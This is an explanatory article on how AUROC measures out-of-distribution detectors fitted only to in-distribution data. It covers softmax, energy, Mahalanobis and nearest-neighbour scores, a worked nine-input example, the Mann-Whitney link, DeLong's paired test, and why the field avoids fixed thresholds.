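# How AUROC is used to compare outlier detectors that have seen no outliers

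## How can a detector find outliers it has never seen?

Outlier detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. In machine learning it is mostly used as a safeguard. A classifier assigns one of its fixed labels to every input, even one that looks nothing like the training data, and a detector running beside it can flag unusual inputs for a person or a fallback procedure to handle. Researchers usually compare these detectors by a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It may seem odd that many of the detectors are fitted only to ordinary data, with no examples of outliers.

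A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on), sorts every new picture into one of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for outlier detectors, gives the example of a picture of an apple or a mountain, for which every class the network can choose is wrong. New photographs of airplanes and birds from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID) data. The apple is an outlier, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Calling the apple OOD means only that it doesn't come from the ID source, so a test also has to name an outlier distribution, the particular source of the outliers, which might be fruit, landscapes, printed digits or random noise.

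A detector gives each input $x$ an anomaly score $s(x)$, with higher scores meaning more anomalous, and flags $x$ if $s(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Suppose an engineer fixes the threshold and runs the detector on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images mixed with 200 pictures of fruit.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers (fruit) | 140 true positives | 60 false negatives | 200 |
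| ID images (CIFAR-10) | 50 false positives | 950 true negatives | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of outliers that the detector flags, here 140/200, or 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags, here 50/1,000, or 5%. Each rate is calculated within a single class, so neither depends on the prevalence of outliers, which is one input in six in this test. Together, the two rates are the detector's operating point at that threshold. A lower threshold might catch 180 of the fruit pictures but also raise 200 false alarms, giving a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random outlier scores above a random ID input.

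Authors disagree about which class to call positive. Zhang and colleagues choose the outliers, as in the table. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, choose the ID images, as do many others. Their "95% TPR" means that 95% of ID images pass unflagged, which is an FPR of 5% in the table's terms, and their "FPR" is the share of outliers that the detector misses. The common abbreviation FPR95 therefore stands for different quantities in different papers. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

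### Three names for neighbouring tasks

Different research communities have worked on this problem under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to sort them out. OOD detection is usually added to a classifier with several known classes, and should reject inputs from any other class without harming the classification of the rest. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class and looks for any departure from it, whether a foreign object or a scratch on a familiar one. Novelty detection looks for new classes to learn from, whereas in anomaly detection they would be treated as possible faults or fraud.

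Some studies use these terms interchangeably and others keep them apart, according to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022). *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example that if cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. It then drops the distinction on the grounds that the methods are essentially the same. Yang and colleagues use "outlier detection" more narrowly, to mean cleaning a dataset that already has outliers mixed into it, with no separate training stage. By contrast, the detectors in these AUROC comparisons learn from ID data first and then score new inputs.

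### Scores built from ID data alone

Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up in front of a classifier. The ID data, though, are at hand, and one can model them and treat a poor fit as suspicious. In its most direct form this means estimating the probability density of ID inputs, $\hat p(x)$, and scoring each input by how low its density is:

$$s(x) = -\log \hat p(x).$$

The reasoning is that a model trained to assign high likelihood to its own data should assign low likelihood to other data. A detector built this way has seen no outliers, but it still relies on an assumption about them, that they fall where ID data are sparse. The *Unifying Review* calls the basis for this the concentration assumption, which holds that normal data are concentrated in a small part of the input space and anomalies are not. Several classic methods go further and implicitly assume that anomalies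 are spread uniformly over the whole space. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that, given enough data, a classifier trained to separate normal data from uniform noise estimates the same regions as these methods do.

With images, however, a model can assign higher densities to outliers than to the kind of data it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a neural network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and then measured its densities on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, a rescaled negative log-density that can serve directly as an anomaly score, with higher values meaning more anomalous. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39, so the score rated the outliers as more normal on average.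 Two other types of density model behaved the same way. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) says that these models tend to assign higher likelihood to data that are "simpler" than the training set.

Failures of this sort are one reason to take the score from the classifier itself. A classifier computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p(k \mid x) = e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of how ordinary an input is. With the sign turned so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

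$$s(x) = -\max_k p(k \mid x).$$

Training rewards the network for giving high probability to one class for each ID input, but not for other inputs. The detector therefore relies on the assumption that the classifier spreads its probability across classes when given an outlier. This is often not literally true. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits trained on the MNIST dataset, its average top probability was 91%. The detector still reached an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received an even higher probability. Detection requires only that the scores differ between the two groups, so it can work even though the probabilities may be useless as measures of confidence.

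The softmax discards something on the way. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so the maximum softmax probability reflects only the gaps between logits and nothing of their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

$$s(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

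where $T$ is a temperature parameter, set to 1 in the simplest case. The sum inside the logarithm is dominated by the largest logit. Training tends to raise the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy $E$ of ID inputs, and the assumption is that outliers produce smaller logits overall and so keep a higher energy. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house number to which the same network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, nearly indistinguishable, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. In their tests on six outlier datasets, converted to outliers as positives, the average TPR at a 5% FPR rose from about 49% with softmax to 67% with energy. The argument from training describes a tendency, however, and guarantees nothing: the training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so a shared shift in the logits does not change the loss either.

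Other scores go one step further back, to the features. Before computing its logits, a network turns an image into a list of a few hundred numbers, its feature vector $h(x)$, and images of the same class tend to have similar vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, both from ID training data. With the sign reversed from theirs, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

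$$s(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID features hardly vary. The score relies on the assumptions that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that outliers land far from every centre. In a test with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, this distance in its plain form flagged 54.5% of the outliers at a 5% FPR, compared with 32.5% for the maximum softmax probability. These rates are converted because Lee and colleagues count ID images as positive.

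Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked the Gaussian part of that assumption with a statistical test on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their own score does without any assumed shape. They scale each feature vector to unit length, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, order the training vectors by their distance from it, and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$:

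$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

If even the $k$-th closest training example is far away, the input lies in a region with few training examples. For CIFAR-10, $k$ was 50. The method still assumes that outliers lie far from ID examples in feature space. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average TPR of about 71% at a 5% FPR across five outlier datasets, compared with about 62% for the Mahalanobis distance (both figures are again converted).

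*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses two small artificial datasets to show how much a score's AUROC depends on these assumptions, even when the score works as designed. Both datasets consist of points in a plane, with two ID classes that a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule each separate perfectly. In the first, the outliers lie far from all ID points and from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from its boundary, so softmax confidence ranks every outlier as more normal than every ID point, an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point achieves 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points beside them, and softmax confidence achieves 100% while the distance score achieves 32.5%.

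The softmax, energy and feature-distance scores also share a weakness, because they all rely on features that a network learned for telling ID classes apart. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the closely related task of open-set recognition, describes existing methods as detecting novelty by the absence of familiar features. An apple may differ from all ten CIFAR-10 classes in ways that don't help to tell those classes apart, and then its feature vector may not look unusual. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss inputs made anomalous by new features that the pretrained network represents poorly.

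### Building without outliers and testing with them

None of the five formulas requires an outlier, and neither does setting a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses the nearest-neighbour score, sets its threshold in a typical way. It computes the score for each of $n$ reference ID examples, sorts the scores in ascending order, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th score. If later ID inputs resemble the reference set, the detector will wrongly flag about one in twenty of them.

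So we can set the FPR in advance using ID data alone. We can't estimate the TPR this way, because it is the share of outliers that score above the threshold, and the reference set contains no outliers. Computing the AUROC also requires labeled outliers, because it compares their scores with those of ID examples. Tajwar and colleagues describe some of their experiments as free of outlier data. No outlier influenced the training or settings of the detectors in those experiments, but every AUROC was computed on a test set of labeled ID and outlier examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used outliers only at test time, taking images from other datasets or generating noise. The source dataset determines an image's label, so every image from another dataset counts as an outlier.

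A claim that a detector "uses no outliers" is therefore a claim about how it was built. Testing always requires outliers, but outlier access means using them in pretraining, training, tuning or choosing a method. Such access comes in degrees. Liang and colleagues, for example, tuned the settings of their detector ODIN on outlier images. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues keep the outliers used for tuning separate from those used for testing. For CIFAR-10, they train the classifier on 50,000 ID images and reserve 1,000 outlier images from 20 categories for tuning, none of which appear among the test outliers. The test includes near outliers, which closely resemble the ID images (such as pictures of everyday objects from other collections), and far outliers, which plainly differ from them (such as handwritten digits and surface textures).

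A single detector's AUROC can vary widely with the choice of test outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability of their MNIST digit classifier against several sources of outliers, using the same classifier and ID test images each time. The AUROC was 85% for letters in printed typefaces, 96% for handwritten characters from other alphabets, and 99% for uniform random noise.

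## What does the area under the ROC curve measure?

The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 85% for printed letters, so a random letter scores higher than a random in-distribution digit about 85% of the time.

### From the curve to random pairs

Let $S_{\text{out}}$ be the score of a random outlier and $S_{\text{in}}$ the score of a random ID input, drawn independently. At threshold $\lambda$ the two rates are

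$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{out}} \ge \lambda), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = P(S_{\text{in}} \ge \lambda).$$

With a very high threshold, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, each rate rises or stays the same, until the detector flags everything and the curve ends at (1, 1).

Suppose that the scores take finitely many values, as they do in any test set. When the threshold drops to a value $v$, the detector starts to flag the inputs that score exactly $v$. The FPR rises by $P(S_{\text{in}} = v)$ and the TPR by $P(S_{\text{out}} = v)$, and a straight line joins the old point to the new one. (An engineer could reach any point on that line by flagging the inputs that score $v$ at random, with some fixed probability.) The strip under the line is a trapezoid of width $P(S_{\text{in}} = v)$, and its average height is the old TPR plus half the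 increase. Adding up the strips gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_v P(S_{\text{in}} = v)\left[P(S_{\text{out}} > v) + \tfrac12 P(S_{\text{out}} = v)\right] = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac12 P(S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{in}}).$$

For continuous scores ties have probability zero, the sum becomes an integral, and the area is simply the probability that the outlier scores higher.

This argument holds for any shape of the two score distributions, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) stress in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper written for radiologists. They credit the result to Green and Swets, who worked on human perception in the 1960s. In a standard experiment in that field, a subject receives two stimuli, one pure noise and the other a signal with noise added, and has to pick out the signal. Green and Swets showed that the area under the curve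 equals the share of correct choices.

If the scores do happen to be Gaussian, the area has a simple formula. The difference $S_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{in}}$ is then Gaussian too, and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{out}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{in}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When both classes have the same spread, a gap of one standard deviation between their means gives an AUROC of 0.76, a gap of 1.8 gives 0.90 and a gap of 3 gives 0.98.

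### Nine inputs worked in full

Suppose a test set has five ID inputs, with scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four outliers, with scores 3, 5, 7 and 8. Pairing each outlier with each ID input gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. A pair counts for one point if the outlier has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie.

| Outlier's score | ID scores below it | ID scores equal to it | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
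| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 4 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | none | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | none | 5 |

The total is 16.5 points out of 20, an AUROC of 0.825. Sweeping the threshold downwards over the same scores gives the curve itself:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100 |
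| 5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 |

The last column also adds up to 0.825. The curve moves straight up when the threshold passes an outlier and straight right when it passes an ID input. At 3, the threshold passes one of each, so the curve moves diagonally. The average height of that step is 0.875, halfway between 0.75 and 1, which is why the tie counts as half a point.

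The AUROC is also the average percentile rank of the outliers among the ID data. An outlier's percentile rank is the share of ID scores below its own, with ties counted as one half, which equals its points in the pair-counting table divided by 5. The four outliers have percentile ranks of 50%, 80%, 100% and 100%, and their mean is 82.5%. An AUROC of 0.90 means that, on average, an outlier looks more anomalous than 90% of ordinary inputs.

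### The Mann-Whitney statistic

Statisticians were counting such pairs long before anyone used them to judge outlier detectors. The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether values from one group tend to exceed values from another. Its statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the member of the chosen group has the higher value, plus half the number of ties. With $m$ outliers and $n$ ID inputs,

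$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{mn}.$$

We can find $U$ without comparing every pair by sorting all the scores together, numbering them from the lowest, and adding up the outliers' ranks. In the example, the two inputs that score 3 share ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5. The outliers' ranks are then 3.5, 6, 8 and 9, which add up to 26.5. The lowest possible sum for four outliers is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so $U = 26.5 - 10 = 16.5$. For a benchmark with 10,000 inputs in each class, this method replaces 100 million comparisons with one sort.

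Bamber (1975) connected the area to this statistic in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, and Hanley and McNeil illustrated the connection with a radiologist's ratings of 109 CT images, 58 from patients without disease and 51 from patients with it. The radiologist rated each image on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing the two images in each of the 2,958 possible pairs, one from each group, gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points.

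A five-point scale produces many ties, here 310 pairs. Counting each tie as zero would lower the result to 0.84, and counting each as a full point would raise it to 0.95, so the half-point rule matters when scores are coarse. Some published formulas omit the rule. The estimator in *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) gives credit only when the positive case scores strictly higher, which would change the worked example's result from 0.825 to 0.80. The difference vanishes with continuous scores, but detector scores that look continuous can still tie. For instance, when one logit exceeds the other nine by 20 or more, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the maximum softmax probability to exactly 1, so all such inputs are tied.

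### What leaves the number unchanged

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing function $g$ preserves that order, so $g(s(x))$ has the same ROC curve as $s(x)$. In the worked example, the highest outlier could score 8,000 instead of 8 without changing the result. A detector also gets the same AUROC whether it uses the Mahalanobis distance or its square, or, if all images are the same size, a negative log-density or the same quantity in bits per dimension. The AUROC can therefore compare detectors whose scores have no common unit, such as a softmax probability and a distance in feature space.

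The function has to be the same for every input. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score (with $T = 1$) come from the same logits, but they are not rescalings of each other, because

$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x),$$

and the largest logit differs from input to input. The two scores can therefore put the same images in a different order and have different AUROCs, as they usually do.

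Because AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, a high AUROC is also no evidence that the scores are meaningful as probabilities. If a detector is meant to output the probability that an input is an outlier, dividing every output by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, since neither the TPR nor the FPR does. If every outlier in the example appeared ten times, the detector would get 165 points out of 200, which is again 0.825. This holds only if the mix of outliers stays the same as their number grows. Hanley and McNeil see this as a reason to use the area, because it separates a test's ability to discriminate from the circumstances of its use. But they point out that the real mixture of patients and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error still affect how useful the test is in practice.

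### Perfect, useless and reversed rankings

An AUROC of 1 means every outlier in the test scores higher than every ID input, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. A score that is the same for all inputs has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Random scores also have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

The converse doesn't hold, since an informative score can also have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose ID inputs score 4, 5 and 6, while outliers score 1, 2, 8 and 9. The outlier has the higher score in 6 of the 12 pairs of an outlier and an ID input, so the AUROC is 0.5. Yet flagging any score at least 2.5 away from 5 would catch every outlier with no false alarms. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it evaluates only the rule that a higher score is more anomalous.

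The AUROC can take any value from 0 to 1. Grolleau and colleagues give its range as 0.5 to 1, which is what one would expect of a sensible medical model, but softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0 on one of Tajwar and colleagues' artificial datasets. A value below 0.5 means that outliers tend to score lower than inliers. Reversing the sign of the score changes an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so a detector at 0.10 would rise to 0.90.

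Reversing the score is harder to justify for a detector that has seen no outliers, because choosing the score's direction requires outliers, or at least an assumption about them. An engineer who knew how Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 density model failed on house numbers could reverse its score, but the same reversal would harm their model trained on house numbers, which didn't fail in this way. An AUROC of 0.10 is therefore a very poor result for a detector whose direction was fixed in advance, even though its score contains as much information about the outliers in the test as a score with an AUROC of 0.90.

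### How precise is the estimate?

A test set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and another sample from the same two sources would give a somewhat different AUROC. With 1,000 outliers and 1,000 ID inputs, there are a million pairs, but each outlier appears in 1,000 of them. An outlier that happens to be easy to detect is ranked correctly in nearly all of its pairs, so the pairs are not independent trials. The usual formula for a proportion assumes that they are, so the standard error it gives for an AUROC of 0.90, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0003$, is too small.

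Hanley and McNeil's formula accounts for this overlap. For a true AUROC of $A$, with $m$ outliers and $n$ ID inputs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random outliers both outscore the same ID input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one outlier outscores two random ID inputs. If the pairs were independent, both probabilities would equal $A^2$, and only the first term would remain. The actual values depend on the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They recommend the values that follow from exponentially distributed scores, because these are simple and slightly cautious for areas above 0.80:

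$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For $A = 0.90$ these give $Q_1 = 0.8182$ and $Q_2 = 0.8526$, compared with $A^2 = 0.81$. With 1,000 inputs of each class,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 999 \times 0.00818 + 999 \times 0.04263}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0071.$$

This is over twenty times the naive figure. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 0.886 to 0.914. Halving its width requires four times as many inputs. Grolleau and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb in medicine that a study should have at least 100 cases and 100 controls. With that many, the interval around an AUROC of 0.90 is about ±0.044, far too wide to separate two detectors that differ by one percentage point.

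Adding ID images without adding outliers barely reduces the standard error. With 10,000 ID inputs and 1,000 outliers, the formula gives 0.0066. The smaller class limits the precision, and ID images are usually easier to collect than outliers. The choice of formula also matters when the classes are this unequal in size. Grolleau and colleagues use a variant that replaces both $m$ and $n$ in the numerator with half the total sample size. It agrees with Hanley and McNeil's formula when the classes are equal in size, but here it gives 0.0053.

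The symmetric interval becomes unreliable when the AUROC is near 1, because the estimates can't exceed 1 and their distribution has a longer tail on the lower side. Very small samples cause a similar problem. The worked example has only nine inputs, so the standard error is about 0.15 and the usual interval would run from 0.52 to 1.13. Hanley and McNeil suggest an asymmetric interval in such cases.

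### Two detectors on the same inputs

Benchmarks normally run every detector on the same test images. If a test set happens to contain many easy outliers, all the detectors benefit, so their AUROCs rise and fall together from sample to sample. The difference between two of them is then more stable than either AUROC alone. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\hat A_1 - \hat A_2) = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_1) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat A_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat A_1, \hat A_2)},$$

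and a test for independent samples wrongly leaves out the covariance. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) likens the correction to a paired t-test, which compares each patient with themselves and not with other patients.

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives the usual method for estimating the covariance. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. It starts from each input's contribution to the AUROC, which statisticians call its placement value. For an outlier this is its percentile rank among the ID scores, and for an ID input it is the share of outliers that score above it, again with ties counted as one half.

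Suppose a second detector gives the nine inputs of the worked example the same scores as before, except that the outlier with a score of 3 now gets a 5. Its AUROC is 0.90, an improvement of 0.075. The placement values of the two detectors are:

| Input (score from the first detector) | First detector | Second detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier (3) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Outlier (5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
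| Outlier (7) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outlier (8) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ID (3) | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |
| ID (4) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| ID (6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Within each class the differences average 0.075, as they must. DeLong's variance for the improvement is the sample variance of the outliers' differences divided by the number of outliers, plus the same quantity for the ID inputs:

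$$\frac{0.0225}{4} + \frac{0.0125}{5} \approx 0.0081.$$

The standard error is the square root, about 0.09. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would have given 0.19. The improvement divided by its standard error is the test statistic $z$, here 0.83, and a value this small is no evidence of a real difference. (Nine inputs are in any case too few for the normal approximation that the test uses.)

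The correction can change whether a difference is significant, even with realistic numbers. The two AUROC estimates in this small example have a correlation of 0.80. Suppose two detectors with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 have the same correlation on a test set of 1,000 outliers and 1,000 ID inputs. An unpaired test gives $z = 1.0$, which is far from significant, and their separate confidence intervals overlap heavily. The paired test gives $z = 2.3$, which is significant at the 5% level. Anyone who judges a benchmark table by whether the intervals overlap will therefore miss real differences.

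The same correlation affects how large a test set needs to be. If each detector is tested on separate inputs, Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula gives about 6,200 inputs of each class per detector for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.90 and 0.91 (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). If the detectors share inputs and the correlation is 0.80, about 1,200 of each class would be enough. Hanley and McNeil warn that their table of sample sizes is unsuitable for shared inputs. Grolleau and colleagues note that the expected difference alone doesn't determine the sample size, and their tool simulates the paired test on pilot data or user-specified score distributions.

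Another way to estimate the standard error is to resample the test set, which is called bootstrapping. The software package *pROC* draws new test sets from the old one with replacement, by default keeping the number of inputs in each class unchanged. It computes both AUROCs on each new set and uses the spread of their differences as the standard error. Bootstrapping also works for measures whose standard error has no convenient formula. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), for example, uses DeLong's test for the AUROC and a paired bootstrap for recall and other measures.

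All of these methods treat the detectors as fixed. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, note that DeLong's test compares two fixed models on test data independent of their training data. When they simulated two equally good models under those conditions, the test gave a false positive close to 5% of the time, as intended, even with only 50 cases in each class. They say other researchers found the test far too conservative because they misused it by training and testing on the same data.

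Retraining a network from a different random starting point produces a different detector with a different AUROC, even when the scoring formula is the same. A significant result from a paired test on one trained network can therefore show that, say, energy beats softmax confidence only on that network. Showing that it does so on networks of that type requires repeating the training several times and including the variation between runs.

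### What the interval covers

The standard error measures how much the AUROC would vary if one drew new inputs from the same two sources. It takes the outlier distribution as given and assumes that the draws are independent, so a thousand video frames of the same ten objects would carry much less information than the formula supposes. For an AUROC of 0.85 with 1,000 inputs in each class, the 95% interval is about ±0.017. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, the difference in AUROC between printed letters and random noise was eight times as large as that margin. Testing on a million more letters would have made the 85% for letters more precise, but it would not have helped predict the AUROC for noise.

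The AUROC also depends only on which source an input comes from, not on whether the classifier labels an ID image correctly. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 by their AUROC for outliers and by how well their scores identified images on which the classifier did worse than the best possible predictor. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones.

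For a fixed detector, one ID source and one outlier source, a true AUROC of $A$ guarantees the following, and a reported AUROC guarantees it up to sampling error:

- A random outlier outscores a random ID input with probability $A$, if each tie counts as half a win.
- The average percentile rank of the outliers among the ID scores is $A$.
- The average TPR is $A$ when every FPR from 0 to 1 has equal weight, though the TPR at any particular FPR may be much higher or lower.
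- All of this stays true at any prevalence of outliers and after any strictly increasing transformation of the score.

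## Why are these detectors scored over all thresholds?

Researchers judge a detector by its average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1, even though an engineer who installs it has to choose one threshold. They do this mainly because they don't have the information needed to choose a threshold fairly.

### What a threshold depends on

Choosing a threshold that balances misses against false alarms requires estimates of both rates, but ID data provide only the false-alarm rate. An engineer with labeled anomalies could compare the anomalies' scores with those of normal data and adjust the threshold. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) notes that this is impossible for unsupervised models, which makes the choice of threshold subjective. The paper therefore relies mainly on the AUROC.

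Even a sample of outliers wouldn't be enough to choose the best threshold, which also depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each kind of error is. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) notes that the share of anomalies is unknown in practice. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) compares methods by AUROC and leaves the threshold to the detector's user, since the acceptable risk may depend on the application. The paper's detector trains on 100,000 outlier images, so this reason applies just as much to detectors that have seen outliers.

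Giving every detector the same threshold doesn't work, because their scores have different units. With the energy score, a threshold of −5 would flag neither of the two images in the example from Liu and colleagues. With softmax confidence, whose score never falls below −1, it would flag every possible input. Thresholds between 0 and 1 can also fail. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) tested detectors at thresholds of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and on one dataset the TCL method flagged nothing at any of them. Its TPR and FPR were both zero, so all its scores were below 0.01, but we can't tell from these rates whether the anomalies ranked above the normal data.

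The AUROC avoids these difficulties because it uses only the order of the scores.

### How the convention began

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave several of these reasons in a 2016 paper, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They first noted that if one class is much more common than the other, a detector can achieve high accuracy by always guessing that class. On the earlier test set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 fruit pictures, a detector that flags nothing is 83% accurate. A useful detector therefore needs a threshold at which it catches some outliers, and the choice of threshold depends on the trade-off between misses and false alarms. They wrote that the AUROC "sidesteps" this choice.

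Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), because they considered the AUROC less than ideal when the two classes differ greatly in size. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, and recall is another name for the TPR. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on prevalence, and a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 95% both for detecting photographs of scenes among CIFAR-10 images and for detecting product reviews among film reviews. With outliers as positives, the AUPR was 97% in the first test, where outliers made up 67% of the inputs, and 60% in the second, where they made up 11%. The AUPR also changes with the choice of positive class, so they reported it with each class as the positive one.

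Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper set out standard tasks along with the metrics. According to the *Unified Survey*, earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing datasets as outliers. Other researchers could then compute the same number on the same images, which probably helped the convention spread.

In 2017, Liang and colleagues added two measures at a single threshold, FPR95 and the "detection error", which is the average of the two error rates at that threshold. One of those rates is fixed at 5%, so the detection error is only a rescaling of FPR95. For example, when the baseline missed 34.7% of outliers, its detection error was (5 + 34.7)/2, or 19.9%.

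If FPR95 treats ID images as positives, an engineer could set its threshold without any outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) instead defines FPR95 with outliers as positives, so outliers are needed to find the threshold that catches 95% of them.

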